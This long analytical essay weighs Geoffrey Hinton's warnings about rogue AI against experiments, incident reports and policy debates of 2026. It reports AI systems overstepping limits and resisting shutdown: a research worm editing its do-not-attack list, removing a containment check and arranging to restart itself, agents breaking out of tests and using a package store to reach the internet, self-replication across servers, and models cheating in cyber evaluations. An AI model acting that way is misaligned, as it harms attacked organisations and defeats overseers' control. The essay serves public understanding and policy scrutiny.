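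The researchers released the worm on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines that imitated a company's servers, workstations and smaller devices such as cameras and printers. They ran the test 15 times. Each run started from a single attacking machine and lasted seven days, and the worm operated without human help.

| Stage | Mean number of machines per run | Share of all 33 machines |
|---|---|---|
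| Worm identified the flaw | 31.3 | 94.8% |
| Worm gained administrator-level access | 23.1 | 70.0% |
| Worm copied itself and ran | 20.4 | 61.8% |

Guan and colleagues write that the worm exploited 73.8 per cent of the network and replicated to 61.8 per cent of it. The second figure is a share of all 33 machines, but the first is a share of only the 31.3 machines whose flaws the worm had identified. The worm exploited 23.1 machines, which is 70.0 per cent of the network. The error is small and doesn't affect the paper's conclusions.

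Most individual attacks failed. The researchers put the success rate at 44 per cent of attempts, but their results for each machine add up to 337 successes in 996 attempts, or about a third, so the 44 per cent probably leaves out some of the failures. The worm got as far as it did because copies on different machines kept returning to the difficult targets, sharing any passwords they had found, until one attempt worked. It broke into the easiest machine on the first attempt in all 15 runs, but into each of the two hardest only once, after about 50 attempts across the runs.

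#### What "a new security flaw" means

In Buntz, Hinton says that a conventional worm looks for the same flaw everywhere, whereas this one "looks around and finds a new security flaw". That is right in the sense that the flaw may differ from the one on the last machine, but it would mislead listeners if they took "new" to mean zero-days. The researchers had planted at least one weakness on every machine, drawing on standard catalogues of the flaws and mistakes that real attackers exploit. Some were well-known software bugs with published fixes, and others were errors such as default passwords. The worm had to work out which weakness it was facing, but security specialists already knew about all of them.

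Three of the 33 machines had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training data ended. The worm read public advisories about them and gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. Although the flaws were already public, the result matters because organisations often take a long time to install patches. The fix for the flaw that WannaCry used had been available for months when the attack began.

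Defenders can fix known flaws before an attack, unlike zero-days, and this worm showed no sign of being able to break into a machine whose known flaws had all been fixed. But fixing all of them is difficult, whereas a single patch was enough to stop WannaCry.

#### How much computing it needed

The worm runs on an ordinary open-weight model from 2025, which had no extra training and fits on one GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI models. No AI company could cut off the worm's access to the model, and this is the study's strongest support for the misuse part of Hinton's case.

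"One GPU" is what a copy of the model needs, but the experiment's 15 runs shared 30 GPUs outside the test network, or about two per run. The main runs therefore didn't test whether the worm could keep itself going on stolen computing power, which is central to the paper's claim that an attacker would pay nothing for each new infection. In a separate test, Guan and colleagues gave the worm administrator access to machines with GPUs, and in 22 of 32 attempts (68.8 per cent) it set up a working model there and started a new copy of itself. They showed that the worm can spread and that it can supply its own computing power, but not in the same run.

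The model also relied heavily on software the researchers wrote, which broke each attack into phases, fed the model relevant technical guidance and handled most of the work of copying the worm. The model often made syntax errors when it had to install the worm unaided. A criminal would have to build similar software, and the researchers withheld the details that would make this easier, so the skill needed has so far fallen less than the cost of computing.

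#### How a defended network would differ

A real company's network would usually be harder to attack. Every machine in the test had a way in, while an attacker on a well-run network has to find the few that do. The test network had no antivirus software or active firewall, and every machine could reach every other. Many companies divide their networks so that someone who breaks into a reception computer can't reach the payroll system. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't cover finding rare targets on a mostly secure network or surviving active monitoring.

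The worm was also slow, taking about five days to reach half the network because each target required hundreds of queries to the model. That would give an alert security team time to respond, although faster chips and more efficient models will shorten that time.

Other choices made the worm weaker than a criminal's might be. The researchers gave it no means of hiding, and they used a small model that was not among the best even of its own generation. These limits made it harder for the worm to spread, while the easy network made it easier, and the experiment can't show which effect was larger. The experiment is good evidence that a worm of this kind works, but it doesn't provide an estimate of how far one would spread through a defended company.

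#### What the worm did unprompted

The worm did three things relevant to rogue AI that nobody had instructed it to do. The researchers had given it a list of machines it must not attack, and several times it edited the list so that it could attack one of them. Copies of the worm also removed a check meant to stop them running outside the laboratory, after a bug made the check fail on some machines inside the laboratory. In two runs, a copy arranged to restart itself if someone shut it down.

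None of these copies got out of the test environment. The researchers had assumed that the worm would defeat any barrier it could reach, so they put the essential barriers in the host computers' software, outside the virtual machines. This qualifies Hinton's point about outthinking AI, because people can isolate an agent well by keeping the controls out of its reach, without anticipating its every move. OpenAI's package store failed as a barrier because agents could reach it and it had flaws. However, the Toronto worm ran on a weak model, and a stronger one might find flaws in the host computers' software too.

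Human error is a more immediate problem. Guan and colleagues accidentally included the test network's administrator passwords with the worm in one run, which they left out of their results. The worm found the passwords and spread rapidly. The researchers stopped the copies by hand but missed one, and the worm spread again.

### Palisade's replication tests

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes another experiment, which combined the two parts of the Toronto study. Researchers at Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, told an agent to break into a server, copy a complete language model onto it along with the software that turns the model into an agent, and start the copy running. A run succeeded if the copy answered requests.

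The Qwen models copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they copied one of the open-weight Qwen models. Air and colleagues leave out runs in which the model refused the task, so the last column below gives the rate with refusals counted as failures.

| Model | Successes in runs without a refusal | Rate | Rate with refusals counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 of 36 | 6% | 6% |
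| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6 of 37 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 29 of 36 | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 47 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0 of 85 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12 of 36 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 9 of 47 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0 of 25 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 4 of 31 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 16 of 48 | 33% | 27% |

The rate that excludes refusals is the better guide to misuse of the Qwen models, because an attacker who runs a model on his own machine can keep rephrasing a refused request. Guan and colleagues point out that he can also bypass the model's built-in safeguards. Refusals are part of the protection for the Claude and GPT models, which people can use only through the companies' servers.

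Of these results, the improvement over time best supports Hinton's claim that the ability to escape control is growing. The success rate rose from 6 per cent with Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, to 81 per cent with Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Each rate comes from a few dozen runs, so the exact figures are uncertain, but chance can't explain a gap that large. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since. The improvement doesn't bear on Hinton's claim about intentions, because the agents were doing as they were told.

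Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could make further copies. They gave a Qwen agent one prompt on a machine in Canada. It broke into a server in the United States and installed a copy, which did the same to a server in Finland, and that copy did the same to one in India. The researchers ended the sequence after 2 hours and 41 minutes. This was one successful demonstration. In repeated trials where the agents had to launch the next attack themselves, only 2 of 32 runs with one Qwen model and 1 of 16 with another produced a working copy.

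The servers were easy targets, even easier than Toronto's. Each had one simple flaw and no additional defences, and the agent knew which server to attack. Defenders of a real network might also notice someone transferring a file as large as a language model.

### From "can" to "will"

Neither experiment measures how often such attacks will happen. Air and colleagues distinguish an AI system's capability to replicate from its propensity to try, and they tested only capability. They cite earlier work on propensity, including a 2025 study in which more than half of the models tried to replicate themselves under operational pressure. But the researchers in that study had given the models access to the computers they would need.

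*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) offers a way to separate these kinds of evidence. Matsuoka, a computer scientist at the Japanese research institute RIKEN, examines a different threat, hidden instructions that lie dormant in AI agents until triggered. He grades evidence by whether it comes from a controlled demonstration, an observation of a real product, a confirmed incident or a hypothesis. Under his rules, several demonstrations of separate parts of an attack do not count as an observed attack, and none of them can be used to estimate how common the attack is. By that standard, the Toronto and Palisade results are controlled demonstrations, and the summer's test incidents rank higher because agents broke into real systems.

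Attackers will very likely misuse AI more as it improves. People have released destructive worms before, and there is no reason to think they have lost the motive. Attackers have also begun to use AI agents. Guan and colleagues note that in the Chinese espionage campaign of 2025, Claude Code carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the operation, and people stepped in at only four to six decision points. It is less clear that attackers will choose worms like Toronto's. A criminal who can already get in with a stolen password has little reason to build a complicated new tool, and a worm that he can't fully control may draw more attention than he wants.

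The number of attacks by rogue AI depends less on motive than on how often agents go wrong and how many of them people run. Anthropic's count works out at about one break-in per 23,500 test runs, and AISI's at out-of-bounds actions in about one run in 12. In both cases the testers had told the agents to attack something, so the rates are a poor guide to how often an agent would go wrong while booking flights or fixing a website. Anthropic's rate also includes runs in which the model may have had no route to the internet.

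Still, rare failures could add up. At Anthropic's figure of one in 23,500, a million such runs would produce about 43 break-ins. If companies run far more agents each year, incidents could rise even as each new model behaves better than the last.

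## Hinton's case against relying on companies' assurances

Anthropic counted the break-ins behind the figure of one in 23,500, and much of what the public knows about agents going wrong comes from the companies that build them. Hinton's second claim at Ai4 was about how far to trust such companies. "Companies investing in AI have a vested interest in telling you two things," he said, according to Egan. The two things were that AI won't go rogue and that it won't cause mass unemployment. He didn't say that either assurance was false. His phrase "companies investing in AI" covers chip makers and cloud providers as well as AI developers.

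Hinton made the rest of his argument in the panel's exchange about regulation, which Buntz reports most fully. He said that all industries would like to escape regulation, and gave tobacco as his example. He said the AI industry had spent "a lot" of money persuading people that developing AI is like a car's accelerator and regulation is like its brakes. He compared regulation to the steering wheel instead, because it lets people choose where the technology goes. He concluded that the rules can't be left to people like Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX develops AI models, and Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta.

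In comparing AI companies to tobacco companies, Hinton is quoted as saying only that the tobacco industry didn't want regulation. Tobacco companies also did something worse, publicly disputing for decades that smoking causes cancer while their own scientists accepted that it did. Showing that AI companies do the same would require evidence that they deny in public what their researchers have found in private. The summer's disclosures don't provide that evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic published long and unflattering accounts of what their agents had done, although OpenAI did so only after Hugging Face had announced the intrusion.

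*Geoffrey Hinton's Warning*, a commentator's blog post, quotes a blunter version of the steering wheel comparison, in which the big companies ask to develop a "very fast car without a steering wheel". The comparison fits some rules better than others. A duty to publish test results, or to pay for damage, can change what companies build without delaying it much. But the power to block a model's release is also a brake, because a government can use it to delay the model. Hinton doesn't seem to object much to slowing AI down, since Kennedy, who interviewed him in November, puts him firmly among those who want to do so.

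### Motives and safeguards

Hinton argued directly that companies have a motive to reassure the public. He based his separate view of whether their safeguards are adequate on the summer's incidents and on his belief that people can't keep control of more intelligent systems by outthinking them. In his reported remarks, he did not describe an audit of any company's safeguards.

The incidents partly support that view. They showed that several testers had failed to isolate their agents and that some took weeks or months to notice. They are weaker evidence about the safeguards on the products people buy, because OpenAI had switched off its usual filters for the tests and Anthropic's models had instructions to attack. Hinton's belief about control concerns systems more intelligent than their makers. A safeguard could be adequate for a model sold in 2026 and useless against such a system, so this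 part of his reasoning is mostly a warning about the future.

Hinton's 2025 interview with Rogelberg suggests that companies' assurances could also be wrong without being dishonest. He said that short-term profits drive research for the companies' owners, while the researchers follow their curiosity and work on narrow problems, such as how to make a computer generate convincing videos. On this account, nobody has the job of asking where the work leads. *Geoffrey Hinton's Warning* quotes him as saying that "almost no resources" go into working out how to make AI systems care about people. If he is right, a company's assurance could be sincere and still be unreliable, because the company never did the research that would have shown it to be wrong.

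This criticism is harder to dismiss than an accusation of lying and easier to test, since outsiders could in principle find out how much a company spends on safety research and what its staff have checked.

### What a vested interest shows

A motive to make a claim doesn't make it false, but it does reduce how much anyone can learn from hearing it. A car's brakes usually work, but a dealer has a vested interest in saying so either way, so a customer learns less from the dealer's assurance.

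As a hypothetical example, suppose an observer thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that a model is under control. A disinterested tester would say it was under control 90 per cent of the time if that were true and 10 per cent of the time if it weren't. The tester's assurance should raise the observer's estimate to about 95 per cent. The model's seller would give the same assurance 99 per cent of the time if it were true and 90 per cent of the time if it weren't, so the seller's assurance should raise the estimate only from 70 to about 72 per cent.

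The estimate doesn't fall in either case. The seller's assurance is nearly worthless as evidence, but it isn't evidence of danger. Hinton's argument therefore supports checking companies' claims, but not assuming they are false, which some of the coverage came close to doing.

By the same reasoning, a company's statement deserves more weight when it goes against the company's interest. Anthropic's admission that Claude broke into real organisations is more believable than its opinion that the cause was mainly operational, because customers and regulators will find the opinion more comforting. Sceptics who cite the incident reports as proof of danger but dismiss the explanations in them are not necessarily inconsistent.

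### Companies that warn of danger

The more serious problem for Hinton's argument is that some AI companies don't reassure people at all. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years and raise unemployment to 10 to 20 per cent. Buntz adds that Amodei wanted companies and the government to stop sugar-coating this. Amodei's warning is the opposite of the second assurance on Hinton's list. On the first, Kennedy notes that Amodei has talked of superintelligent AI wiping out humanity.

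By September 2026, others in the AI industry were also voicing concern. According to Ma, OpenAI and SpaceX had backed Anthropic's calls to slow the development of frontier models. *Sen. Mark Warner says U.S. can strengthen AI safety without losing race* (PBS News, 2026) described prominent figures in the field asking for stronger government oversight. A week later, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reported that technology executives had appealed to the United Nations. These actions would be surprising if every company wanted only to calm the public and avoid regulation.

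Part of the industry behaves as Hinton described. Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which sells most of the chips that AI developers use, and he has disputed that AI's effects on jobs will be mainly negative. He has also attacked Hinton's predictions, and Hinton replied in October, as Constantin (2026) reports in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*. Nvidia gains from every company's spending on AI, so Huang's optimism is about what one would expect if vested interests shaped his views.

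A defender of Hinton could argue that a company that warns the public AI might be catastrophic can still assure its customers that it builds its own models carefully. Huang made a jibe to this effect, saying that Amodei "believes that AI is so scary that only they should do it". Andrew Ng goes further and says that the companies exaggerate the danger to win favourable laws.

However, this reply weakens Hinton's argument. If self-interest explains both why companies reassure people and why they frighten them, it no longer predicts what any company will say. The advice to discount a company's statements in both directions is still sensible, but it is less than Hinton claimed.

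Another reply is that the warnings have done the companies little financial harm. Investors bought shares in Anthropic's stock market offering in November although Amodei, its chief executive, had been warning for years about what the technology might do. Kennedy quotes the investor Paul Kedrosky, who sees people treating AI as a chance to make money "while at the same time being very nervous". Warnings that don't put off investors aren't much of a sacrifice, but they could still be honest, and nobody can tell from the share price whether Amodei believes what he says.

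Hinton's own answer, which is to look at what companies do, is probably the best one. He told Kennedy it was good that Anthropic at least warns of the dangers, but he wasn't persuaded by its reason for continuing, which is that China might otherwise get there first. According to Ma, he had similarly said in September that the companies' call for a slowdown was better than nothing but not good enough. On this account, commercial pressure shows more in what companies keep building than in what their executives say about risk, because even executives who are frightened and say so have competitors to keep up with and investors to repay.

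This also explains why Hinton put Musk on his list. Musk has warned about AI for years, so he is a poor example of someone who says it won't go rogue, but he runs an AI company and would have a large say in the rules if governments left them to the industry.

### The 2024 letter

Hinton distrusted AI companies' assurances years before the incidents. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Hinton endorsed it, along with the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

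The signatories wrote that AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight, which is close to what Hinton said in Las Vegas. They also wrote, though he did not say this there, that the companies hold much non-public information about what their systems can do, how well their protective measures work and how likely different kinds of harm are. The companies had only weak obligations to share some of this with governments, and none to share it with the public.

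Hinton's argument that companies' assurances are unreliable depends on companies having both private information and a reason to slant it. If outsiders could see everything a company sees, they could check its claims, and its motives would hardly matter. If a company had private information but no reason to slant it, people could reasonably take its word.

The letter asked companies to protect employees, who were among the few people able to tell the public what was happening inside them. The signatories wanted companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism, set up an anonymous way to raise concerns, support open criticism, and not punish staff who went public after other routes had failed. The issue came up again in October 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three employees. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, quote one who believes the company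 fired them "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI". That is one side of an employment dispute, but other staff may become more reluctant to speak even if it is inaccurate.

The summer's incidents also showed that AI companies can be unaware of security incidents, a problem the letter didn't address. Hugging Face noticed the attack on its servers before OpenAI did, and Anthropic didn't find a January break-in until August. Better whistleblower protection and stricter disclosure duties would have done little to inform the public about those cases until someone looked for them, because companies can't disclose incidents they don't know about.

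### What Hinton wants governments to do

At Ai4, Hinton said that companies should at minimum have to test powerful AI systems before releasing them and disclose the results to government. WAV Group, the only source for this proposal, doesn't say who would design the tests or what would happen if a model failed. It also reports that Hinton argued companies should pay the writers and artists whose work they use for training.

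As reported, the proposal doesn't fully answer his objection. A company that tests its own model can choose easy tests, and its vested interest in a good result gives it a reason to. Ma reports that by late September he wanted the government to have independent evaluators who would test the models. That fits his argument much better, because it removes the need to trust the company's choice of tests as well as its report.

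Neither version would necessarily have prevented the incidents that worried him. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, and nearly all of the agents involved ran on a research model that was not meant for release. A rule that applies at release doesn't cover a model that nobody plans to release, or one that does damage before it is released. To cover such cases, the government would need some knowledge of how companies train and test models internally.

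An independent tester isn't necessarily competent either, as AISI's own incident shows, but a government tester has less reason than a company to play down such an incident.

### The Senate briefing

Hinton took his case to Congress six weeks after Ai4. Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, was convening a bipartisan briefing on the "extraordinary dangers" of AI. It took place in private on 16 September. Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, named the other speakers as Max Tegmark, a physicist and AI researcher at MIT, and Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. Cotra's presence let senators hear from someone who, unlike Hinton, had seen evidence inside a company.

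The briefing was private, so most of what is known about it comes from the speakers. Hinton told reporters afterwards that Congress may have only a year left to impose safety measures. He later told The Atlantic that one argument had resonated with the senators, a comparison with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which checks the safety of medicines in the United States. Tegmark took up the same idea, and *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon* (Cirrone, 2026) reports that he wants an "FDA for AI".

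Regulating AI like drugs would require considerably more than the minimum Hinton set out at Ai4. A drug company pays for trials of its own product, much as an AI company might run its own tests, but the FDA examines the data and the company can't sell the drug without the agency's approval. Disclosure alone would leave the decision to release with the company. A general-purpose model would also be harder to assess than a drug for a stated illness, because it has thousands of uses, and the summer's agents behaved in ways their testers hadn't thought to forbid.

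A week after the briefing, Sanders went further. Barrett reports that he and other lawmakers unveiled a bill to permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry. The bill fits poorly with Hinton's stated view. He told The Atlantic that the point of regulation "is not to stop people developing things", or to stop them getting rich. But in October he joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI, so his position may have been hardening.

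### US law in December 2026

Congress has not passed any of the main proposals to regulate frontier models. In mid-September, Saxena (2026) found in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 bills had reached a vote of the full House of Representatives.

The White House preferred to let the industry police itself. On 29 September President Trump hosted technology executives for the signing of a voluntary safety pact, which he called "almost a constitution". A photograph in KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump’s Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* shows Musk and Huang on either side of him. The pact seems very close to the kind of arrangement Hinton had warned against in August. A week after the signing, Rao (2026) wrote in *Calls for AI regulation grow as experts warn of dystopian future* that demands for rules were growing but the White House showed little interest.

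By December, "self-policing" no longer fully described the policy. The administration had set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the administration gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, and that a formal system of approval before release would in effect put its existing approach into law. This goes some way towards what Hinton wants. But an auditor paid by the company has an interest in keeping the relationship friendly, and the administration can change a policy that rests on its own wishes.

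Three proposals in Congress would create firmer rules. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced AI and would let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | What distinguishes it | Compared with what Hinton asked for |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Sets no binding federal safety standards | Provides for evaluation, but leaves most open about what a model must pass |
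| MONITOR Act | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model | Closest to the FDA comparison |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Puts government evaluators inside companies and makes developers liable for unintended harm to third parties | Closest to his call for independent evaluators |

Each goes beyond the minimum he set out at Ai4, which would let a company release a model that did badly as long as it disclosed the results.

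The FRONTIER Act has changed the most. In June, Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, circulated a draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. That version included provisions for independent audits and incident reports, with heavier duties for larger developers. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) explains that it was meant to replace a patchwork of state rules with national ones. The revised version leaves stronger state laws in place, as do the other two proposals. Hashim and colleagues call this a remarkable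 shift in what is politically acceptable.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would do the most to take release decisions away from the companies. Judging by the summer's events, it has the same weakness as any other rule tied to release.

The SAFE AI Act, from two Democrats and the Republican Celeste Maloy, is better suited to accidents of that kind. Evaluators working inside OpenAI might have seen the message board, and a company in Hugging Face's position would have a clearer claim for damages. The draft would also let the government put a brake on AI by requiring limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so even if Congress had passed it in December 2026, they would not have begun until about June 2028, about nine months after the end of the one year that Hinton gave Congress.

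## How Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and others answered

Andrew Ng distrusts AI companies about as much as Hinton does, but he accuses them of exaggerating the dangers of AI. He and Fei-Fei Li answered Hinton on the panel, and Ben Goertzel told CNN at the conference what he thought of the same incidents. Most of the other people who joined these arguments over the summer weren't replying to Hinton. Jeetu Patel, a Cisco executive, spoke about AI agents elsewhere at Ai4, and AI companies argued publicly about open-weight models in the two weeks before the panel.

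### Ng on fear and concentrated power

Ng accepted on stage that AI brings security risks. According to Buntz, he objected to the idea of AI as a new species that might one day take control of the world. He attributed the models' hacking skills to their training on the public internet, which makes them good at many things, from exams such as the SAT to cyberattacks. On this view, skill at hacking is not a sign of a hostile mind.

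This explains where the skill comes from, but not why OpenAI's agents used it on Hugging Face. They probably did so partly because later training had rewarded agents for getting around restrictions. Ng disputes the takeover story, but Hinton's forecast of more cyberattacks doesn't depend on it, so Ng could accept the forecast in full.

Ng's accusation against the companies is more specific than Hinton's. He said that prominent AI labs were often behind the fearmongering, and that they wanted to "drive laws that crack down on open-weight models". The AI Wire's *Andrew Ng* (2026), a summary of a long interview from the same month, gives his account of the motive. A company that has spent billions of dollars training a model finds it inconvenient when someone else releases a comparable one for free, and regulation would impose a "high toll" on newcomers that established companies can bear more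 easily. In an earlier newsletter letter, The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom* (2025), Ng wrote that a few entrepreneurs had used the supposed dangers of their technology to attract investors.

Hinton distrusts the companies, so he thinks governments should regulate them. Ng worries more about concentrated power. WAV Group reports that he was sceptical of both government and corporate control, and feared a few companies would decide how everyone else gets access to AI.

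His case is stronger without the accusation of bad faith. *A Fable about the future of power*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, discusses Anthropic's decision to keep the capabilities of its Mythos model to itself. It allows that Anthropic may have meant well, but argues that the public should ask who gets to make such a decision. A company that sincerely fears its model still gains power over customers and competitors by choosing who may use it.

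Ng and Hinton are closer on regulation than their exchange on stage suggests. In a June 2026 letter, *AI Regulations Must Balance Innovation and Risk*, Ng called a new White House executive order on frontier models "a close call" but a reasonable compromise. The order led to a voluntary scheme for testing models before release. At Ai4, Hinton called for, at minimum, compulsory testing with the results disclosed to government.

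Ng also worries that exaggerated predictions of catastrophe produce bad policy and discourage people from learning about AI. His examples, in Buntz, were a high school student who had become depressed because ChatGPT wrote as well as she could hope to, and another student who asked which subject would still be relevant in three years. Both students seem to have been discouraged by AI's capabilities rather than by its dangers, and two cases can't show how common the problem is.

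He reassures such students that people have decades of context that AI lacks, and he sees no plausible way for AI to close that gap for many decades. But the gap is also a security concern. AISI's agent pursued two real developers because words in their projects and email addresses happened to match words in its test, and with more context it might have left them alone.

### Li on science fiction and shades of grey

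Egan reports that Li criticised "doomerism" and fearmongering but also found "total utopian talk" unhelpful. She wanted "science, not science fiction" in the debate, and said that fear does not help policymakers make rational policy.

Li's demand is a weak criticism of Hinton's forecast about cyberattacks. The Toronto worm is an experiment with published methods and results, and investigators could read the logs from the summer's incidents. The demand is a fair criticism of his longest-range warnings, though, because no measurement supports his estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI wipes out humanity.

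She called the choice between open and closed models artificial, and said that "journalism is not helping". As an example of combining openness with restriction, she pointed out that nuclear physicists generally publish their research while governments tightly control uranium and other fissile materials.

An AI developer can publish a model's training data and code as well as its weights, publish only the weights, or let customers use the model only through the developer's own servers. *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (2026), from Stanford HAI, the institute that Li co-founded, argues that science and society need truly open-source models because releasing only the weights leaves much of a model hidden.

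The comparison with physics doesn't settle whether model weights are more like uranium or a physics paper. Like uranium, weights provide the capability itself, and someone who has them needs little further expertise to run the model. But they can spread as easily as a paper, since anyone can copy the file. Governments can count and guard uranium because it is scarce and heavy. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent in AI, so some proposals focus on chip exports. Ng told his interviewer that comparing AI to nuclear weapons had "no basis in fact", but Li was making a narrower point about what to publish.

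WAV Group reports that Li rejected the idea that society could undo the release of AI. She preferred targeted rules in health care, finance, transport and other sectors that already have regulatory frameworks. Regulators in these sectors already know what harms to look for, such as dangerous misdiagnoses in medicine and fraud in banking, so they don't have to define the dangers of AI in general.

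Sector rules would have done little about the incidents Hinton found scary, because OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test and no hospital or bank was using them. Li's approach would need to add rules for the developers of general-purpose models, at least while they train and test those models.

### Whether an agent is still a tool

Li called AI a "double-edged" tool that does harm if people don't use it the right way. DeepLearning.AI, the education company Ng founded, made the strongest case for this view in an article on the July breach, *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* (2026). People had trained the models to find security weaknesses, run them on a hacking benchmark, and switched off safeguards, including monitoring meant to catch an agent acting outside its sandbox. The article concludes, "Whoever removes known safety measures owns what happens next." Human decisions or mistakes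 also contributed to the summer's other three incidents.

Calling AI a tool can mean that people are responsible for what it does, or that it does only what its user makes it do. The incidents are consistent with only the first meaning, because nobody at OpenAI directed an agent to attack Hugging Face. A court or a regulator could hold OpenAI responsible without assuming that its staff were in control, just as a dog's owner may have to pay when the dog bites someone without being told to.

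The DeepLearning.AI article itself reports evidence that complicates the "tool" view. AISI found that all five frontier models it tested tried to cheat in its cyber evaluations, at rates between 8 and 14 per cent, which it considers a lower bound. In about half of the runs in which GPT-5.6 Sol cheated, it attacked a system other than its intended target. The rates come from hacking tests and don't carry over to office work, but the results show that attacks on the wrong target aren't limited to one badly run test at OpenAI.

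Goertzel described the agents as amoral and unaware that they were cheating, which is closer to Li's position than to Hinton's. But he also thought the incidents showed the importance of making AI care about people, which no one would want from an ordinary tool.

Patel told the Ai4 audience that agents are like brilliant teenagers with poor judgement and no fear of consequences. A week later, in the interview *Parenting Your AI Agents for Best Results* (Bronsdon, 2026), he argued that fixed lists of permitted and forbidden actions are already obsolete because agents can find ways around them. He distinguishes control over access from control over actions. For example, an agent with access to someone's inbox might be allowed to book a restaurant but not to write to the board of directors. Patel wants software to monitor agents, intercept them when they cross a boundary and quarantine them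 if necessary.

OpenAI's package store illustrates the difference. Agents were allowed to use the store, so an access rule would have let them in. They then used it as a message board and a way out to the internet, which only a check on their actions could have caught. But about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents used the board, far more than the few teenagers a parent supervises. At that scale, other software has to do most of the supervising, and someone has to trust that software.

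Patel wasn't answering Hinton. Like Hinton, he thinks agents can evade rules, but he is more confident that supervision will work. Narcisi (2026), in *Cisco’s Jeetu Patel*, describes Cisco's AI Defense and other products, and Patel's hope that businesses will "delegate fearlessly" to agents. Patel also has a commercial interest, since Cisco does best if customers keep using agents but worry enough about them to buy protection.

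### Whether companies use fear to shape the rules

Ng is right that leading companies warn loudly about AI. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) described OpenAI's appeal in September. At the start of December, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all pleaded for strict limits on the same day. These appeals fit Ng's description of the companies better than Hinton's, but frightened people would also make them.

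In "Pacing the Frontier", a letter of 28 July, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing automated AI development (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). A cynic could reply that a slowdown protects whichever companies are ahead, and many of the signatories presumably own shares in those companies.

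A commercial motive doesn't make a warning or an assurance false. People with no model to sell, including Hinton and the staff of AISI and METR, have given similar warnings, and Ng's argument is no reason to dismiss them.

Even some of Ng's allies think the real risks are now closer to what the warnings describe. Interconnects, a newsletter sympathetic to open models, still holds that people have exaggerated the risks, but concedes that the gap has shrunk.

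Ng's more serious charge is that companies spread fear to get laws against open-weight models. He had some evidence. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported on 22 July that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models, and that companies with closed models stood to benefit from closer scrutiny of open ones. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, said this could amount to regulatory capture, in which established companies bend rules to their own advantage.

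But OpenAI and Anthropic did not act as if they were campaigning together. Within days, OpenAI signed a letter defending open weights. In Massachusetts, Anthropic supported a bill that would have required independent tests every six months and let the state's attorney general sue companies, while OpenAI endorsed a weaker version without those provisions. OpenAI's choice there seems more consistent with Hinton's view that every industry would prefer not to be regulated.

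Dario Amodei denied the charge on 27 July in a statement for Anthropic, saying the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He argued that forbidding American businesses to use them would protect AI companies from competition without stopping criminals. He wanted compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. In August, Kahn (2026) reported that Sacks had accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the offices that issue American driving licences, and that Amodei had defended his position in a rare post on X.

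Amodei welcomed proposals to exempt less capable models, including those from start-ups and universities. That answers part of Ng's complaint about tolls, but it doesn't help a company that trains a model near the frontier and gives it away. That company would face the same testing costs as Anthropic without the subscription income, so even a rule that treats open and closed models equally could discourage open release.

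Besides fear of rogue AI, concerns about trade and rivalry with China also put pressure on open weights. American officials were complaining about Chinese companies that train models on the outputs of American ones, a practice called distillation. The US Trade Representative's office regarded this as a form of intellectual property theft. Officials could have made these complaints even if no company had ever warned of an AI takeover.

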